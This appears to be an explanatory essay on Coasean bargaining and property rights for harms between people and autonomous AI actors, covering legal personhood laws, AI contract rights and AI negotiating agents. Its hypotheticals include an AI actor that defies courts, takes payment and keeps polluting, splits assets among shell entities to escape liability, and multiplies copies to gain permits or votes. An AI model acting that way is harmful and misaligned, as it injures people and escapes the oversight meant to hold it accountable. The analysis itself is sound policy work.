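# Coasean bargaining and property rights as a remedy for harms between humans and AI actors

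## How is bargaining meant to stop one owner from harming another?

Coasean bargaining is negotiation between owners over damage that one does to the other. It is named after the British economist Ronald Coase (1910–2013), who argued in 1960 that neighbours can often settle such damage by one paying the other, if the law makes clear who holds which rights and negotiating costs little. Economists have since applied the idea to factory smoke, polluted rivers and smoking in shared rooms. It also bears on a possible future in which people live alongside AI systems that control their own resources.

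An AI actor is an AI system, or a group of them, that controls resources and pursues goals that no human owner directs. An owner's holding is whatever that owner controls, whether or not the law recognises the ownership. When AI actors and people both have holdings, an AI actor can harm the people next door through what it does with its own land, machines and energy, without any theft or attack. One proposed remedy is to combine property rights with bargaining. Much of its appeal is that it doesn't require the AI actor to care about people, only to want something that people can give it or withhold.

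### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asked how much of the future people could expect to keep if they shared the world with unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want. He began with a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control 99%. One might hope that, on average across all possible outcomes, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things humans like.

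Jessica Taylor had already argued for this conclusion using game theory. She divides the humans into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, all hundred players are in the same position, so each can expect to finish with 1% of the total, and the human groups together with 99%. The same reasoning applies to other starting shares, so a 50–50 world would stay 50–50.

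The weak step is the assumption of being "as good as the AI", which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans with about the same resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that its holder can use for whatever purpose it later settles on, as people can with money. The term comes from the mathematics of board games, and "stealing" here means copying. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian copies the AI's every move until the very end, when the AI makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happiness.

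In the discussion under the essay, Christiano described this as something one might assume for the sake of an argument, not as a forecast, and the essay's own list of ways it could fail includes threats and the physical fragility of human beings. In the same discussion, the commenter Wei Dai pointed out that people, Wei Dai included, kept switching between the claim that humans capture their proportional share of influence and the much stronger claim that capturing it leads to an acceptable outcome. Even if the assumption holds perfectly and the humans keep their 99%, damage between neighbours could still make the outcome unacceptable.

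Suppose a town owns 99% of the land in a valley, and an AI actor owns the remaining 1%, which lies upstream. The AI actor runs a plant there that drains waste into the river. The town still owns 99% of the land, but its residents can't drink the water. Taylor's argument concerned unit-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's loss is another's gain. Pollution violates that condition because it shrinks the total. A secure share of a shrinking total is worth less each year, and rules about shares don't account for that loss.

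An owner with a small holding can also do damage out of proportion to its size. For example, the owner of one hectare upstream can ruin ninety-nine hectares downstream. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave the extreme example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space itself collapses into a different physical state. This might let an agent with very few resources destroy everything unless someone was policing everywhere. The physics is speculative, but the point doesn't depend on it.

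Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of failure. In what he calls negative-sum dynamics, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would, as when two countries build large arsenals though both would have preferred small ones. The remedy is to coordinate through credible and stable commitments, which he says is easier said than done. In the second, deeper kind, good values lose out even when nobody is wasting anything. His example is a "locust-like" value system whose only aim is to grow and burn resources as fast as possible. Others cannot coordinate with it to slow the burning, because fast burning is part of its aim.

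When a plant's waste costs the town more than the plant saves by dumping it, both sides would prefer a different arrangement, as in an arms race. Here, the town would get clean water and the plant would get a payment. Coase's work is about how two owners with nothing else in common might reach such a deal, and what stops them. It doesn't help with harms like a locust swarm, where no such deal is available.

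### Why the harm runs in both directions

Economists call such damage an externality, an effect of one party's action on another that the acting party neither pays for nor is paid for. Externalities can also be beneficial. Harmful ones can arise without malice, as the economist Sebastian Galiani shows in *AI at Your Side* with the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Each steer sells for $300. The first costs $100 to raise, and each further steer costs $50 more than the one before. Each also does $100 of damage to the crops. Because the rancher pays only for raising the cattle, he stops at the fifth steer, which costs $300 and just breaks even. When the crop damage is counted, only the first three are worth raising. The fourth loses $50 and the fifth loses $100, so raising all five wastes $150.

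The standard remedy before 1960, which came from the English economist Arthur Pigou, would be to tax the rancher $100 per steer. The farmer's loss then becomes a cost to the rancher, who stops at three steers. Pigou's followers tended to assume that the task was to restrain whoever did the damage.

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the real choice is which of two parties should bear a harm, because "to avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." Keeping fewer cattle to protect crops, for example, means less meat. Coase also discussed Sturges v Bridgman, an English lawsuit in which a doctor built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen and then could not work because of the noise of the machinery. Stopping the noise meant fewer sweets. Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) introduces the same idea with a river town where a paper mill,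 a water treatment facility and a kayak launch all depend on the same stretch of water.

Coase was comparing costs and leaving fairness aside. Many readers will reasonably resist his claim, because the mill is putting something in the river and the kayakers are not, but the claim holds even if the polluter is plainly at fault. It also holds if an AI actor's losses have no moral weight, because what the AI actor would lose by stopping still sets the lowest payment it would willingly accept to stop.

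Bargaining can make an owner take account of the harm he does to another, even when the law doesn't make him pay for it. In Coase's cattle example, the crop sells for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable for damage, keeping that steer costs him an extra $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, and turning down that money is also a cost. The third steer therefore costs the rancher an extra $3 under either rule, and he makes the same decision about keeping it.

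### A plant and a town

*Solving the problem*, from the open textbook CORE Econ, defines a property right as legal protection of ownership, including the right to exclude others from a thing and to benefit from it or sell it. Property rights can cover more than land or goods. For example, a court can recognise a right to quiet or a right to make noise, and the holder can sell it.

In the river example, suppose the plant's waste harms the town by 150 a year, counting illness, lost fishing and everything else the townspeople would pay to avoid. Running clean would cost the plant 60 a year. The units could be thousands of dollars or anything else that both sides value.

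Suppose first that the town holds the right to clean water, so the plant may discharge only with the town's consent. The AI actor running the plant could offer money for permission, but never more than 60, since it can clean up for 60. The town would want at least 150, so they make no deal and the plant cleans up at its own expense.

Suppose instead that the plant holds a right to discharge. The town must then pay the plant to run clean. The plant will accept any payment above 60, its cost of running clean, and the town will pay anything below 150, the damage it would otherwise suffer. Any payment between 60 and 150 leaves both better off, and they share a total gain of 150 − 60 = 90. The price depends on how well each side bargains. If they split the gain evenly, the town pays 105 and the plant cleans up.

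| | Town holds the right | Plant holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | None | None |
| Who bears the clean-up cost | Plant, 60 | Town, by a payment between 60 and 150 |
| Town's position (even split of the gain) | 0 | −105 |
| Plant's position (even split of the gain) | −60 | +45 |
| Both together | −60 | −60 |

The river is equally clean in both columns, and the two parties together bear the same cost of 60, but who pays depends on who holds the right. With an even split, moving the right from the town to the plant costs the town 105 a year for the same water. Economists who say that the assignment of the right "doesn't matter" mean that it doesn't affect the amount of pollution.

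The outcome in each column is efficient, meaning that no change could make one party better off without making another worse off, but an efficient outcome isn't necessarily safe. If running clean cost the plant 200 instead, the river would be dirty whichever party held the right. If the town held it, the plant would offer between 150 and 200 for permission to discharge, and the town would gain by accepting. If the plant held it, the town would offer at most 150 to keep the river clean, and the plant would refuse. Bargaining of this kind is meant to stop harm only when stopping it is worth more than carrying on, which may be less protection from AI actors than people hope for.

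The victim may also have the cheapest remedy. Suppose the town can remove all of the harm by filtering its water for 40. It would install the filter whether or not it held the right, but if it held the right, it would also sell its permission for between 40 and 60. Galiani recounts a similar example from Coase, in which a factory's smoke does $100 of damage. The factory could stop the smoke with a $90 device, or the neighbours could avoid the damage for $40. A Pigouvian tax of $100 leads the factory to buy the device, so society spends $90 when $40 would have been enough.

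Most real cases are also a matter of degree, unlike the example of the plant and the town, which is all-or-nothing to keep the arithmetic short. In CORE Econ's main example, pesticide from banana plantations poisons a fishing ground. Without bargaining, the plantations grow 80,000 tons a year. Bargaining leads to the efficient amount, 38,000 tons, whether or not the fishermen have a right to clean water. If they don't, they pay the growers to cut back to 38,000. If they do, the growers pay them to let production rise from zero to 38,000. Either way, some pesticide still ends up in the sea.

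### Stigler's theorem and Coase's point

The result in the table is the Coase theorem: with defined rights and no transaction costs, bargaining reaches an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at first. George Stigler, Coase's colleague at Chicago, named the theorem and gave it its first formal wording in his 1966 textbook, writing that "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal." Private cost is the cost to the person deciding, and social cost is the total cost to everyone. The plant's private cost of dumping was zero until the town made its offer, and from then on it was the value of the offer the plant would give up by dumping.

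Stigler also told the best-known story about Coase's argument. Coase first made it in a 1959 article on how the US government allocates radio frequencies, and the Chicago economists thought it was a mistake. About twenty of them had him to dinner to explain why. As Galiani retells it, Stigler remembered the vote moving over two hours from twenty to one against Coase to twenty-one in favour, though the historian Steven Medema has since pointed out that nobody took a vote.

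Readings of the theorem still differ somewhat. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) gives the prevailing one: if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs, rational agents will reach an optimal distribution on their own. This could mean that every starting point leads to the same final distribution, or it could make the weaker claim that different starting points may lead to different distributions, each of them efficient. Lü formalises the possible readings in set theory and shows that some are false and that one is provable if all trades are of an idealised kind. In the example of the plant and the town, the weaker claim holds in full, but the stronger one holds only for the river, because the final distribution of money depends on the starting point.

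Coase spent much of his later career complaining about the fame of the Coase theorem, which assumes that transaction costs are zero. These are the costs of finding the other party, agreeing terms, and monitoring and enforcing the agreement. In 1960 he called the assumption "very unrealistic" and used it only to prepare for the case where the costs are not zero. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* notes that the 1960 article runs to forty-four pages, of which the first four sections, the ones economists took up, fill seven and a half. In *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, Coase (1988) objected to people calling a world without transaction costs Coasean. He replied that it was the world of modern economic theory, "one which I was hoping to persuade economists ..." He pointed out that firms would have no reason to exist in such a world, and that people could experience eternity in a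 split second, since speeding up a deal would also cost nothing.

Coase himself argued that these costs are real and often large, so laws and institutions decide outcomes that the frictionless theory leaves to bargaining. Suppose that reaching and policing an agreement between the plant and the town costs 100. If the town holds the right, nothing changes, because the plant was going to clean up without an agreement. If the plant holds the right, the river stays clean only if the two sides make a deal, which would be worth 90 but cost 100 to make. They don't make it, and the town suffers 150 of harm to save the plant 60. When bargaining was free, the assignment of the right decided only who paid, but now it also decides whether the plant poisons the river.

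In Castile, the Spanish Crown gave the Mesta, an association of migratory shepherds, a legal right to cross farmers' land and graze their flocks on it. Farmers and herders numbered in the millions and could not have negotiated with one another, so, as Galiani notes, the land continued to be used as the law had set out. Historians still disagree about whether this helped Spain by building up its wool trade or held back its farming.

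Coase wanted people to compare bargaining with other arrangements, each with its own costs, rather than treat it as a general cure. One alternative is to bring both activities under a single owner, who will weigh the 60 against the 150 without having to negotiate. Another is direct regulation, where a government orders the plant to run clean. Sometimes the best course is to put up with the harm, because every remedy costs more than it saves. Single ownership is awkward when one of the neighbours is an AI actor, because an AI actor that took over the town would weigh the 150 only if it cared about what the townspeople were losing. The case for bargaining was that it could work even if the AI actor did not care about their losses.

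One strong advantage of bargaining over regulation and taxes is that it requires less information. The official who sets a tax has to find out how much harm the plant does to everyone it affects, and Coase said he could not imagine how anyone would collect that information. In a bargain, the town needs to know only its own losses and the plant only its own costs. This could matter a lot with AI actors, because an outside regulator might find their operations hard to follow.

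### What the result depends on

Bargaining first requires that somebody definitely holds the right in question. In Lü's formal version, every resource belongs to exactly one agent. But many things people care about have no owner. From the early 1950s the chemical company DuPont made Teflon in West Virginia using a compound called PFOA, which got into the water that local farmers and residents used. No law controlled PFOA. As CORE Econ describes the case, DuPont had no established right to use the chemical, the residents had no established right to water free of it, and for years only the company knew anything about its effects. The two sides therefore had no rights to trade, and the residents didn't know there was anything to discuss. A farmer sued in 1998 over dead cattle. In 2017 DuPont paid $671 million to settle more than 3,550 lawsuits, while denying wrongdoing. An AI actor working with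 new materials or new biology could easily put a town in the residents' position, with an even larger gap in knowledge between the two sides.

Bargaining also requires low transaction costs, and the usual obstacle is the number of parties. The example treated the town as a single party negotiating with the plant. A real town has thousands of residents who suffer different amounts, and each has some reason to let the others pay. Galiani cites a 1981 result by Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen that even costless bargaining can break down with three parties, because whatever two of them agree to pay the third, the third can offer one of them a better private deal. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies this worry to firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm's decision reduces demand for the products of all the others. Agreements between a firm and its own staff cannot fix this, even if every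 worker has an AI agent to negotiate for her, because the harm falls on other firms. Agreements among all the firms would address that harm, but such agreements fall apart.

Bargaining between two parties can fail too. The plant knows that its clean-up cost is 60, but the town doesn't, so the plant has good reason to claim it is 140. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that even ideal bargainers may never agree, because nothing determines how they should divide the surplus of 90. Coase granted that this was possible but thought it would be rare. People buy houses and hire secretaries every day despite the same indeterminacy. He wrote that those who can never agree on a price end up with no income and that such traits have little survival value, so he expected human beings to split the difference. This seems right to me about human beings only in the loose sense that markets visibly function,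 and it relies on a long history that has weeded out people who could never agree. AI actors would have a different history, and Coase's argument cannot establish whether training leaves them inclined to split the difference.

The buyer must have the money. If a plant holds the right to pollute and the town cannot raise 60 to buy a clean-up, the plant will keep polluting, however sick the townspeople are.

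Somebody must also enforce both the right and the agreement. Coase looked at how markets had done this. The owners of medieval English fairs provided security and ran their own court for disputes, the court of piepowder. Modern commodity exchanges make their own rules, and most traders obey because they would lose more by being barred from trading than they could gain by cheating once. Retail trade is too scattered for that, so it depends on the state's legal system. No such system stands above states, and Galiani observes that great powers often settle property questions by force.

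Every line of the table depends on an enforcer that the plant cannot defy. Without one, the AI actor can discharge as if it held the right to the water, even when the town does. The town could then offer to pay it to stop, but an AI actor strong enough to ignore a court is also strong enough to take the payment of 105 and keep polluting.

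## Who would hold which rights, and does the starting allocation matter?

The AI actor in the example owned a plant and could make a deal with the town, but current law allows neither. As Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the company that made an AI system owns it, just as the company owns its furniture. The AI cannot make an enforceable contract, so anyone who makes a deal with it can break the deal without penalty. If the other side does perform, the AI's owner can take the proceeds. The owner can also forbid the deal in advance, promise the AI a share and then keep everything, or delete the AI for disobeying.

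None of this hinders bargaining while a company directs its AI, because the town can negotiate with the company and sue it. The problem arises with an AI actor, whose goals no human owner directs. Suppose the town pays an AI actor 105 to run its plant cleanly, and the waste keeps coming. A court may be strong enough to enforce an agreement, but it can't recognise this one, so the town has no enforceable contract. If the AI actor cleans up first and the town then refuses to pay, the AI actor has no claim either. Both can foresee this, so neither has much reason to go first.

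### Laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures want to keep things this way. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, or make related declarations. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's law, from April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

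The laws change little for now, since AI systems already had no rights. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood when deciding a case.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which had not become law by September 2026, would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property of any kind, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation." Three different companies could fill those roles, and the bill doesn't rank them. A town downstream of an AI actor would therefore have someone to sue, but it might take years to establish which company was responsible.

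In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea.

### Holding assets without owning them

An AI actor can control resources without legal title to them, for example through a company. A corporation is a legal person, so it can own the plant and sign an agreement with the town even if an AI makes every decision. According to AI Frontiers, the laws passed so far do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. By contrast, *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for Delaware, where a large share of American companies register, to give an AI agent its own legal entity.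 The entity could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits within a supervised trial scheme.

Cryptocurrency lets an AI agent hold funds without a legal entity. Whoever knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, controls its funds. The network checks that a payment carries the right signature, but not who or what signed it. An AI agent with the key can therefore pay and receive money without a bank account. Even if a statute denies the agent title to the funds, moving them still requires the key.

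This sort of control lets an AI actor cause harm and make simple payments, but it is a poor basis for bargaining. The AI actor has no claim in court if someone steals the wallet, and if it breaks a promise, the town may find no person whose assets a court can seize.

### Contract, property and tort

Salib and Goldstein would give capable AIs private law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injury. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, and companies already have these rights without being conscious. They aim to keep humans safe, and rely on a model in which repeated trade leaves both sides better off than fighting.

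The right to make contracts comes first because it lets each side rely on the other's promise. In one example, an AI invents a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it can spend on its own goals. But a promise of payment is worth little to an AI if its owner or a government can seize the payment, so the AI also needs the right to own property, including money. It also needs the protection of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, because someone who was free to destroy it could open every negotiation with a threat.

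They cite Portugal as a historical warning. The Inquisition there took the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, and this insecurity of property also hurt people who were never in danger themselves. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, since nobody could recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

Salib and Goldstein add that AIs would need a fair hearing in court, at least in these kinds of cases. They are less sure that AIs should have a right to sue over careless harm than over deliberate or reckless harm. If AIs prove extremely good at protecting themselves from accidents, it might be efficient to leave the precautions to them.

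Tort law handles much of the harm between neighbours, and is one of the main ways in which courts recognise a right to clean water or to quiet. It also gives the town a remedy, because an AI actor that owns property has something a court can take. Salib and Goldstein argue more broadly that an AI with no rights has nothing to gain by obeying the law and already expects its owner to shut it down, so further punishments hardly deter it. If the AI has a bank account, a court can fine it in proportion to the offence. They would use such penalties to enforce duties attached to the AI's rights. The law could forbid an AI to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, and could require it to log how it uses its computing power. The penalties would depend on how far a breach helped the AI to escape control, because the breach might not yet have caused any damage.

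They would withhold three other kinds of right. An AI with a right to improve itself might soon become far more powerful than people. People who expected this would have reason to cancel its other rights early, and the AI would have reason to doubt their promises. A right to reproduce would be dangerous because copying an AI takes none of the time and effort that raising a child does. AIs could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude, and the copies might coordinate easily. Broad privacy would let an AI develop dangerous abilities unobserved. It would also make each side's strength harder to judge, and rivals who misjudge this are more likely to fight than to compromise.

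They make no strong prediction about voting. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants, though neither can vote in federal elections. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their property becomes worthless, since that would destroy the benefits of trading with them.

The rights AI actors would be given are hard to separate in practice from the rights they would be denied. An AI actor that owns computers can run more copies of itself on them, and one with money can pay researchers to improve it. The ban on copying therefore limits how an AI actor may use its property, and someone has to inspect that property to enforce the ban. An owner who must admit inspectors at any time has a much weaker right to exclude others than owners usually have. Safety may well justify this, but AI actors would then hold weaker property rights than people do.

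### Copies, mergers and shell companies

Suppose the AI actor at the plant promises to keep the river clean for ten years and then copies itself. Both copies remember making the promise. A court would have to decide whether it binds both of them, which of them owns the plant, and whether the town may sue either one for all the damage. Suppose instead that the AI actor retrains itself and its goals change. A person whose goals change must still keep his contracts, but a court can identify him by his body as the one who signed. If two AI actors merge, the law could apply the rule for companies, under which the merged firm takes on the debts of both. That works only if someone has kept a record of who they were and what they owed.

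Guive Assadi favours property rights for AIs and thinks these rights would keep the peace even if AIs had no use for human labour. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says the rights should go to AIs whose desires persist across different contexts. By that test, it made no sense to give them to Claude 4.5 Opus, a leading model at the time of the interview. The test helps to decide which AIs qualify, but not how many owners there are. A thousand copies with the same lasting desires might be one owner or a thousand. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against AI personhood altogether in *The Rights Monster*, partly on the grounds that frontier systems increasingly resemble swarms.

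The number of owners matters whenever the law gives each owner an equal share. If 99 residents and one AI actor on a river are each entitled to one discharge permit, the AI actor has 1% of the permits. If it makes 98 copies of itself and each copy counts as an owner, it and its copies together have half. AI Frontiers raises the same worry about votes, since one company could create a very large number of digital voters.

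A register of legal entities would avoid some of these puzzles, because the entity would own the plant and owe the duty to the town, whichever copy or version was running it. But AI entities, like the AIs themselves, are easy to multiply, and they cost almost nothing to create. Claudio Zucca's paper, featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability, under which an entity's creditors can reach only that entity's assets. Owners can therefore divide an activity among many entities with little money in each.

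An owner can defeat the town's right by dividing the plant among entities with few assets. If one entity with ample assets owns the plant and must pay for the harm, it will spend 60 a year on running clean to avoid paying 150. Suppose instead that ten entities each own one pipe and have assets of 5. Each pipe does 15 of harm and would cost 6 to clean up. An entity that pollutes can lose at most 5, which is less than the cost of cleaning up, so all ten pollute. The town wins ten lawsuits but collects only 50 for 150 of harm. A minimum capital requirement for each entity helps less than one might expect, because the owner can adjust the number of entities in response.

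Zucca's second concern is that many AI entities run on the same underlying model. A single defect could make them all cause harm at once, so an insurer cannot rely on the good years of some to cover the bad years of others. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive matters most, yet under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. This suggests that the town should look beyond the registered entity to the model's developer. Ohio's bill would instead make the owner or user who directed or employed the AI responsible for harm. A developer could be liable only if a defect in the system's design, construction or instructions caused the harm.

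### Rights that nobody has created yet

Parties can trade a right only if it exists. In the case of the town and the plant, one of them held a right to the river. Much of what AI actors do might affect people through things that have no clear owner, such as the air, the space around the Earth and sunlight. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) explains that this matters for the main theorem in favour of markets, which holds that competitive trade leads to an efficient result. The theorem requires that every effect on outsiders has a price or that someone has been assigned a right over it.

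Courts have disagreed, for example, about whether a landowner has a right to sunlight. The Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach was building a tower that would shade a neighbouring hotel's pool, and in 1959 a Florida appeals court held that the neighbour had no legal right to the sunlight. English law recognises a right to light through a window that has received it for twenty years. A farmer whose fields lay in the shadow of an AI actor's machinery might have a strong claim or none, depending on the country. More could be at stake than a hotel pool, because people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein warn that an AI short of energy would compete with them for it.

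Rights to orbits are even harder to assign. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of space, so no government can sell an orbit outright. If an AI actor's satellites broke up and filled a useful orbit with debris, the other users would have no ownership right to sell or defend.

Governments can create the missing rights. In 1990 the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and issued permits that the stations could trade. It gave most of these valuable permits free to existing stations, largely according to how much fuel each had burned in the past. A rule based on past use favours whoever used the resource most before the law took effect. An AI actor that expected such a rule would gain by quickly increasing its discharges beforehand, while a town that had kept its river clean would have no past use on which to base a claim.

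Another approach is to make the resource itself a legal person, with human guardians to represent it in court, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River in 2017. Utah's statute denying personhood to artificial intelligence also denies it to bodies of water, land, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Legal personhood restricted*), which rules out this approach there. Utah could still give people rights over its rivers.

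Legislatures make most of the choices about who holds which rights, so whether AIs should vote matters more here than it seemed to when the rights already existed. An electorate that included many copies of one AI actor could give that actor the rights to the air.

### A town that cannot pay

When the town was rich enough, who held the right determined who paid but not how clean the river was. Now suppose the town has only 40 in total. The waste still does 150 of harm, measured as the smallest sum the residents would accept to put up with it, and running clean still costs the plant 60.

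| | Plant holds the right | Town holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer can offer | 40 (town) | 60 (plant) |
| Least the seller will accept | 60 (plant) | 150 (town) |
| Deal | None | None |
| River | Polluted | Clean |

If the plant holds the right, the town cannot raise 60 and the pollution continues. Economists who measure value by willingness to pay would call this efficient, because the town's limited ability to pay makes clean water worth only 40, and providing it would cost 60. The outcome also meets the stricter definition of efficiency, because the town cannot become better off without making the plant worse off. But the clean river in the other column is efficient too. Bargaining was free in both cases, so transaction costs don't explain the difference. The starting allocation now affects whether the river is clean as well as who has the money, so the stronger reading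 of the Coase theorem, on which every starting point leads to the same result, fails on both counts.

Borrowing can sometimes make the deal possible. If clean water would bring in an extra 30 from fishing, a lender could advance the town 30 against the catch. The town could then offer up to 70, and the plant would accept. But nobody will lend much against good health or the pleasure of swimming, because neither produces money to repay the loan, so people may find it hardest to borrow to prevent the harms that matter most to them.

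The underlying problem is a wealth effect, a change in what someone will pay or accept because they have become richer or poorer. It can weaken the town's position even when the town holds the right. Residents who were short of food might sell their permission for 55, although they would have refused 150 in better times. (This is separate from the effect that people often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, even when money is no obstacle.) Still, a poor town that holds the right can refuse an offer without having to outbid anyone.

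Calling the polluted river efficient also assumes that the AI actor's costs count in the same way as the residents' illnesses. Perrier's model requires classifying each AI before judging any outcome, as a tool, a delegate acting for somebody else, an agent, or a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Only the last two count alongside humans. If the AI actor counts, ordering it to clean up without compensation leaves it worse off, so the polluted river is efficient. If it is only a tool, and no human bears the cost, the order helps the town and hurts nobody who counts, so the polluted river is inefficient. Perrier treats this classification as separate from the AI's capability, since an AI can be a powerful strategist without having any welfare to count.

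### If the human share of wealth shrinks

The starting allocation can make one side poorer over time. Suppose the town has savings of 200, and its income only covers its other needs. If the plant holds the right, the town must pay at least 60 each year for clean water. If it pays 60, it has 140 left after the first year, 80 after the second and 20 after the third. In the fourth year it can't pay, and the river is dirty from then on. If the town had held the right, it would still have its savings and clean water.

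A smaller share of the world's wealth doesn't necessarily make people poor. Salib and Goldstein think that people who trade with AIs could become immensely wealthy. If total wealth grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 99% to 1%, people would be about ten times richer. The town's 40 would become roughly 400, and if the equipment the plant needs to run clean still cost 60, the town could easily afford it.

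The result is different if running clean means producing less. The plant's price is then the value of the output it gives up, which may have risen along with the value of everything else the AI actor does. If it rose a thousandfold, the price would be 60,000 and the town would have 400. People would find it easier to pay for filters and harder to pay AI actors to leave land, energy or sunlight unused, because they would be bidding against much richer owners for those resources.

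The same growth helps people who hold the right from the start. An AI actor that would lose 60,000 by running clean might offer the town almost that much for permission to pollute, and the town could take the money or refuse and keep its river clean. Assadi's picture of the future, in which people live off land, shares and other property while AIs do all the work, depends on people owning such assets. It would probably be safer to give people the rights to things nobody owns yet early on, because a town with 400 could not buy them later for 60,000.

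## Could AI negotiators make bargaining cheap enough?

In one version of the river example, the plant and the town passed up a deal worth 90 because reaching and policing it would have cost 100. If AI agents could do that work for 10, the deal would go ahead and leave a net gain of 80. These agents would act for people, as a lawyer or broker does, whereas an AI actor pursues its own goals. The AI actor at the plant could bargain for itself, and the town might send an AI agent to bargain with it.

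### What AI agents could do for bargainers

Seb Krier makes the optimistic case for AI negotiators in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity for the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists. He argues that people settle for blunt rules and bans because finding each other, stating exact terms and making a deal binding takes too much time and money. He imagines a future in which everyone has an AI agent that has detailed information about their wishes and can bargain with millions of other agents.

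In one of Krier's examples, a child with asthma lives on a street, and the family's agent announces a price for diesel trucks to drive through. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents drop the price so that she can reach the hospital quickly. A blanket ban would treat all these trips alike. Krier also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming one price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. He thinks legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies.

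Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *The Coasean Singularity*. They list four tasks that make up transaction costs: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. AI agents could do all four very cheaply. An agent can ask for many quotes at once and keep monitoring a contract long after a person would have stopped. It can also start early, because running it takes only computing power. In January 2026, for example, it could be negotiating a rental for the summer of 2027.

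The bigger change may be in deals that nobody attempts today. Nobody hires a lawyer to negotiate over a smell that does them $20 worth of harm a year. If an AI agent could negotiate for a few cents, a very large number of small externalities would become worth bargaining over.

An agent has to know what its client wants, which is easier in some cases than in others. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small mistakes about each can add up. A resident who has to put a price on dirty water is more like the buyer. She may never have thought about what a slightly higher risk of illness is worth to her, and an agent can help her think about it but can't look up the answer.

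### Costs that remain

Krier accepts that agents can't replace the courts. If the delivery company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, someone has to force it to. Escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised, would be enough for many small deals. But escrow secures only the money. If the town puts 105 in escrow for clean water, someone must still check the water, and if the plant controls the sensors, it can control whether it gets paid.

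Some transaction costs could rise because AI makes messages so easy to send. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications: when AI can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort from the applicant, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute site made a related objection to Krier, that some friction is useful because people who overcome it show that they care. If complaining about the plant means giving up an evening for a public meeting, a full hall is evidence that many people care about the waste. If agents can complain without any effort from the people they represent, the plant may receive complaints from everybody, including people who don't mind the waste.

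Compensation also attracts false claims. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. If a plant paid every resident for harm, for example, someone could invent residents and collect their payments. Shahidi and colleagues expect these attacks to become harder to detect as agents learn to pass for humans. Digital identity schemes could help, including one that recognises people by their irises, but they work well only if nearly everyone joins.

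Some parties may also benefit from keeping bargaining difficult. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, warns that large online platforms could restrict how agents communicate, so that customers find it hard to leave. The platforms would then keep much of the gain that easier communication should have given everyone else. An AI actor that ran the network where people's agents met could do the same.

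Copyright gives an early view of such a market. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's deal with the newspaper group News Corp was reportedly worth over $250 million. Most of the deals Jurcys and Fenwick describe are with large media companies. They propose AI agents that would negotiate permission, credit and payment for individual creators too. They think these agents would cut transaction costs but could also fail in new ways, through miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They therefore want human institutions to supervise the agents, which would add a cost.

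### The better negotiator

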